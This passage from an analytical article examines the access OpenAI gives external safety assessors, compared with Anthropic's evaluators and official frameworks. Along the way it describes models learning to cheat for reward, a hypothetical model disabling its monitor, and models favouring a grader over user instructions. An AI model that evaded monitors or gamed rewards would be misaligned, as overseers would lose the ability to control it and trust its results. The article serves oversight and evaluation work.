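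If the engineer isn't on the list and approaches Apollo first, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). But an engineer who thinks a manager ignored a warning may not want the company to know about the meeting.

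The attestation requirement has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat gossip. But that is a much weaker reason to require company approval before a conversation, because Apollo could talk to the engineer and still have to confirm the facts before publication.

### What checkpoints of a frontier run can show

Anyone can download checkpoints from Pythia and OLMo, but neither project has trained a model like OpenAI's largest. The reinforcement learning run that METR will examine is of particular interest because this kind of training rewards a model for results, which it may learn to get by cheating.

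Checkpoints could help testers trace when a behavior emerged. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the final model tries to disable its monitor in 3% of tests. A tester with only the final model would learn that rate but not how it changed during training. A tester with checkpoints might find that the rate was zero a third of the way through training and 0.1% at the two-thirds mark. If the records of interventions showed that engineers changed the reward just after the two-thirds mark, the researchers would have a possible cause to investigate.

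It doesn't prove the change in reward was the cause, because other things changed too. The best test would be to resume training from the earlier checkpoint without the new reward and see whether the behaviour still appears. OpenAI has promised Apollo computing for independent tests, but repeating part of OpenAI's largest run could require far more than the company planned to provide. A smaller run might be enough if the behaviour also appeared in a smaller model.

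Apollo and OpenAI have already found in joint work that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over the user's instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Academics can look for the same trend in open models, but only someone inside a frontier developer can measure it in that developer's training.

Assessors can have access to OpenAI's internal systems without having white-box access to its models. Much of what OpenAI has offered Apollo, METR and Transluce is outside-the-box material, such as transcripts, monitoring records, training data and documentation. An assessor could use a checkpoint to read and alter activations or only to generate text, and OpenAI's descriptions don't make clear which it will allow. Of the four, only Goodfire has the stated task of analysing the models' internals, and its findings go first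 to OpenAI's researchers.

A mechanistic question could therefore be left out of both assessments. If METR finds that a model started cheating late in training, the natural next step is to look for features or circuits that changed at the same time. METR's agreement gives it the relevant checkpoints, while Goodfire has the tools to examine them. OpenAI could let them work on the question together, and it would be a waste not to, but the announced tasks are separate.

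Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An employee who came across a broken commitment while studying something else could follow it up, but an assessor with an agreed scope would first have to ask for more access.

Outsiders also can't replicate the results, because they don't have access to the checkpoints Apollo tested. They can only read Apollo's reports and repeat some of its methods on an open model. OpenAI could partly solve this by letting Apollo and METR test the same checkpoints separately and compare results before either publishes. OpenAI would still choose who does the checking, but one team's mistake would be much easier to catch.

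### The distance from Altman's promise

Critics mostly welcome the assessors but object to how limited their access is. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that only two of the four groups seem allowed to talk to employees. None of the groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

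Former employees are harsher. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a fuller copy of the NPR story, he calls Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly.

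Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer. All three have a grievance against the company, but the published terms support their main complaint. The dismissals may also make remaining staff more cautious with assessors, whether or not each one was justified.

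OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, says OpenAI gives the assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that it chose those that matter most for assessing safety claims. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with more models and information about how test results affect release decisions.

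The point about standards is partly right, since nobody had settled how embedded assessors should work, but there was plenty to build on. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) came out in May, and Apollo published its principles in September. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on minimum conditions for evaluators. The lack of a settled standard also doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised two months earlier.

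Secrecy explains more of the limits on access. CNA reports that AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. OpenAI has some reason to worry, since METR also works inside Anthropic. Even an honest researcher can't forget how one company trains its models when working at the other. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, presumably to reduce this risk.

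OpenAI lets ordinary employees use Slack even though they can also leave for a competitor. It may trust them more than outside assessors because it hired them and can fire them. But an assessor is independent only if the company can't fire them for an unwelcome finding, so OpenAI shouldn't have all the control over assessors that makes employees seem safe.

Technical safeguards might reduce the need for trust. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, an essay on the growing gap between what insiders and outsiders can use, argues that companies will increasingly want systems that stay secure even if an adversary gets an employee's access. The same systems would make it easier to let outsiders fine-tune models or examine their internals through an API. That seems plausible for activations, which a server can limit and log, but it wouldn't help much with conversations.

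OpenAI also faces legal and political pressure. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, and ITPro quotes the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. This pressure gives OpenAI reason both to invite outsiders in and to control what they write down. The narrow terms therefore probably reflect a combination of competition, security and legal caution, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about its decisions to show how much each mattered.

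### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic's progress is the best available test of whether employee-level access is practical, because Anthropic has secrets to protect that are similar to OpenAI's. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

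A group of evaluators objected to this kind of arrangement in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because although Accenture may get wide access, an embarrassing report could damage a partnership that earns it money. Transluce receives no fee from OpenAI, but it has much less access.

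METR's employee-level access at Anthropic comes closer to what both companies promised. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects security vendors' reactions to the news that six METR researchers would get this access. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. They would have to read risk reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests, and would inevitably leave a lot unread. He is right about the workload, and Apollo's six people face the same problem.

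METR's access makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that employee-level access is impossible. On 5 November, METR published a report about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development, which NPR says has increased concern about AI systems building their successors. A company would be unlikely to choose that publicity.

But one non-profit and one business partner are a small start. Anthropic, like OpenAI, decides whom to invite. It says it is discussing pilots that other non-profits would fund themselves, and admits that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting or funding.

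### What the official rules ask for

Neither of the main official frameworks guarantees outsiders employee-level access. Charnock and colleagues interpret the European Union's code of practice as meaning that black-box access can be enough. According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, the code is also supposed to give evaluators versions of a model with minimal safeguards. These versions make dangerous abilities easier to test, but evaluators can use them through an API without seeing any of the model's activations.

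In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using independent external auditors. OpenAI describes its part as independent assessments of its safety controls. An auditor could check many of those controls, such as limits on who can use an unreleased model, without studying how the model works.

OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's much stronger promise in September. If OpenAI treats the accord as its target, it can keep the present limits and say it has kept its commitments. The second Transluce assessment, in early 2027, should show more clearly which promise OpenAI is working towards.
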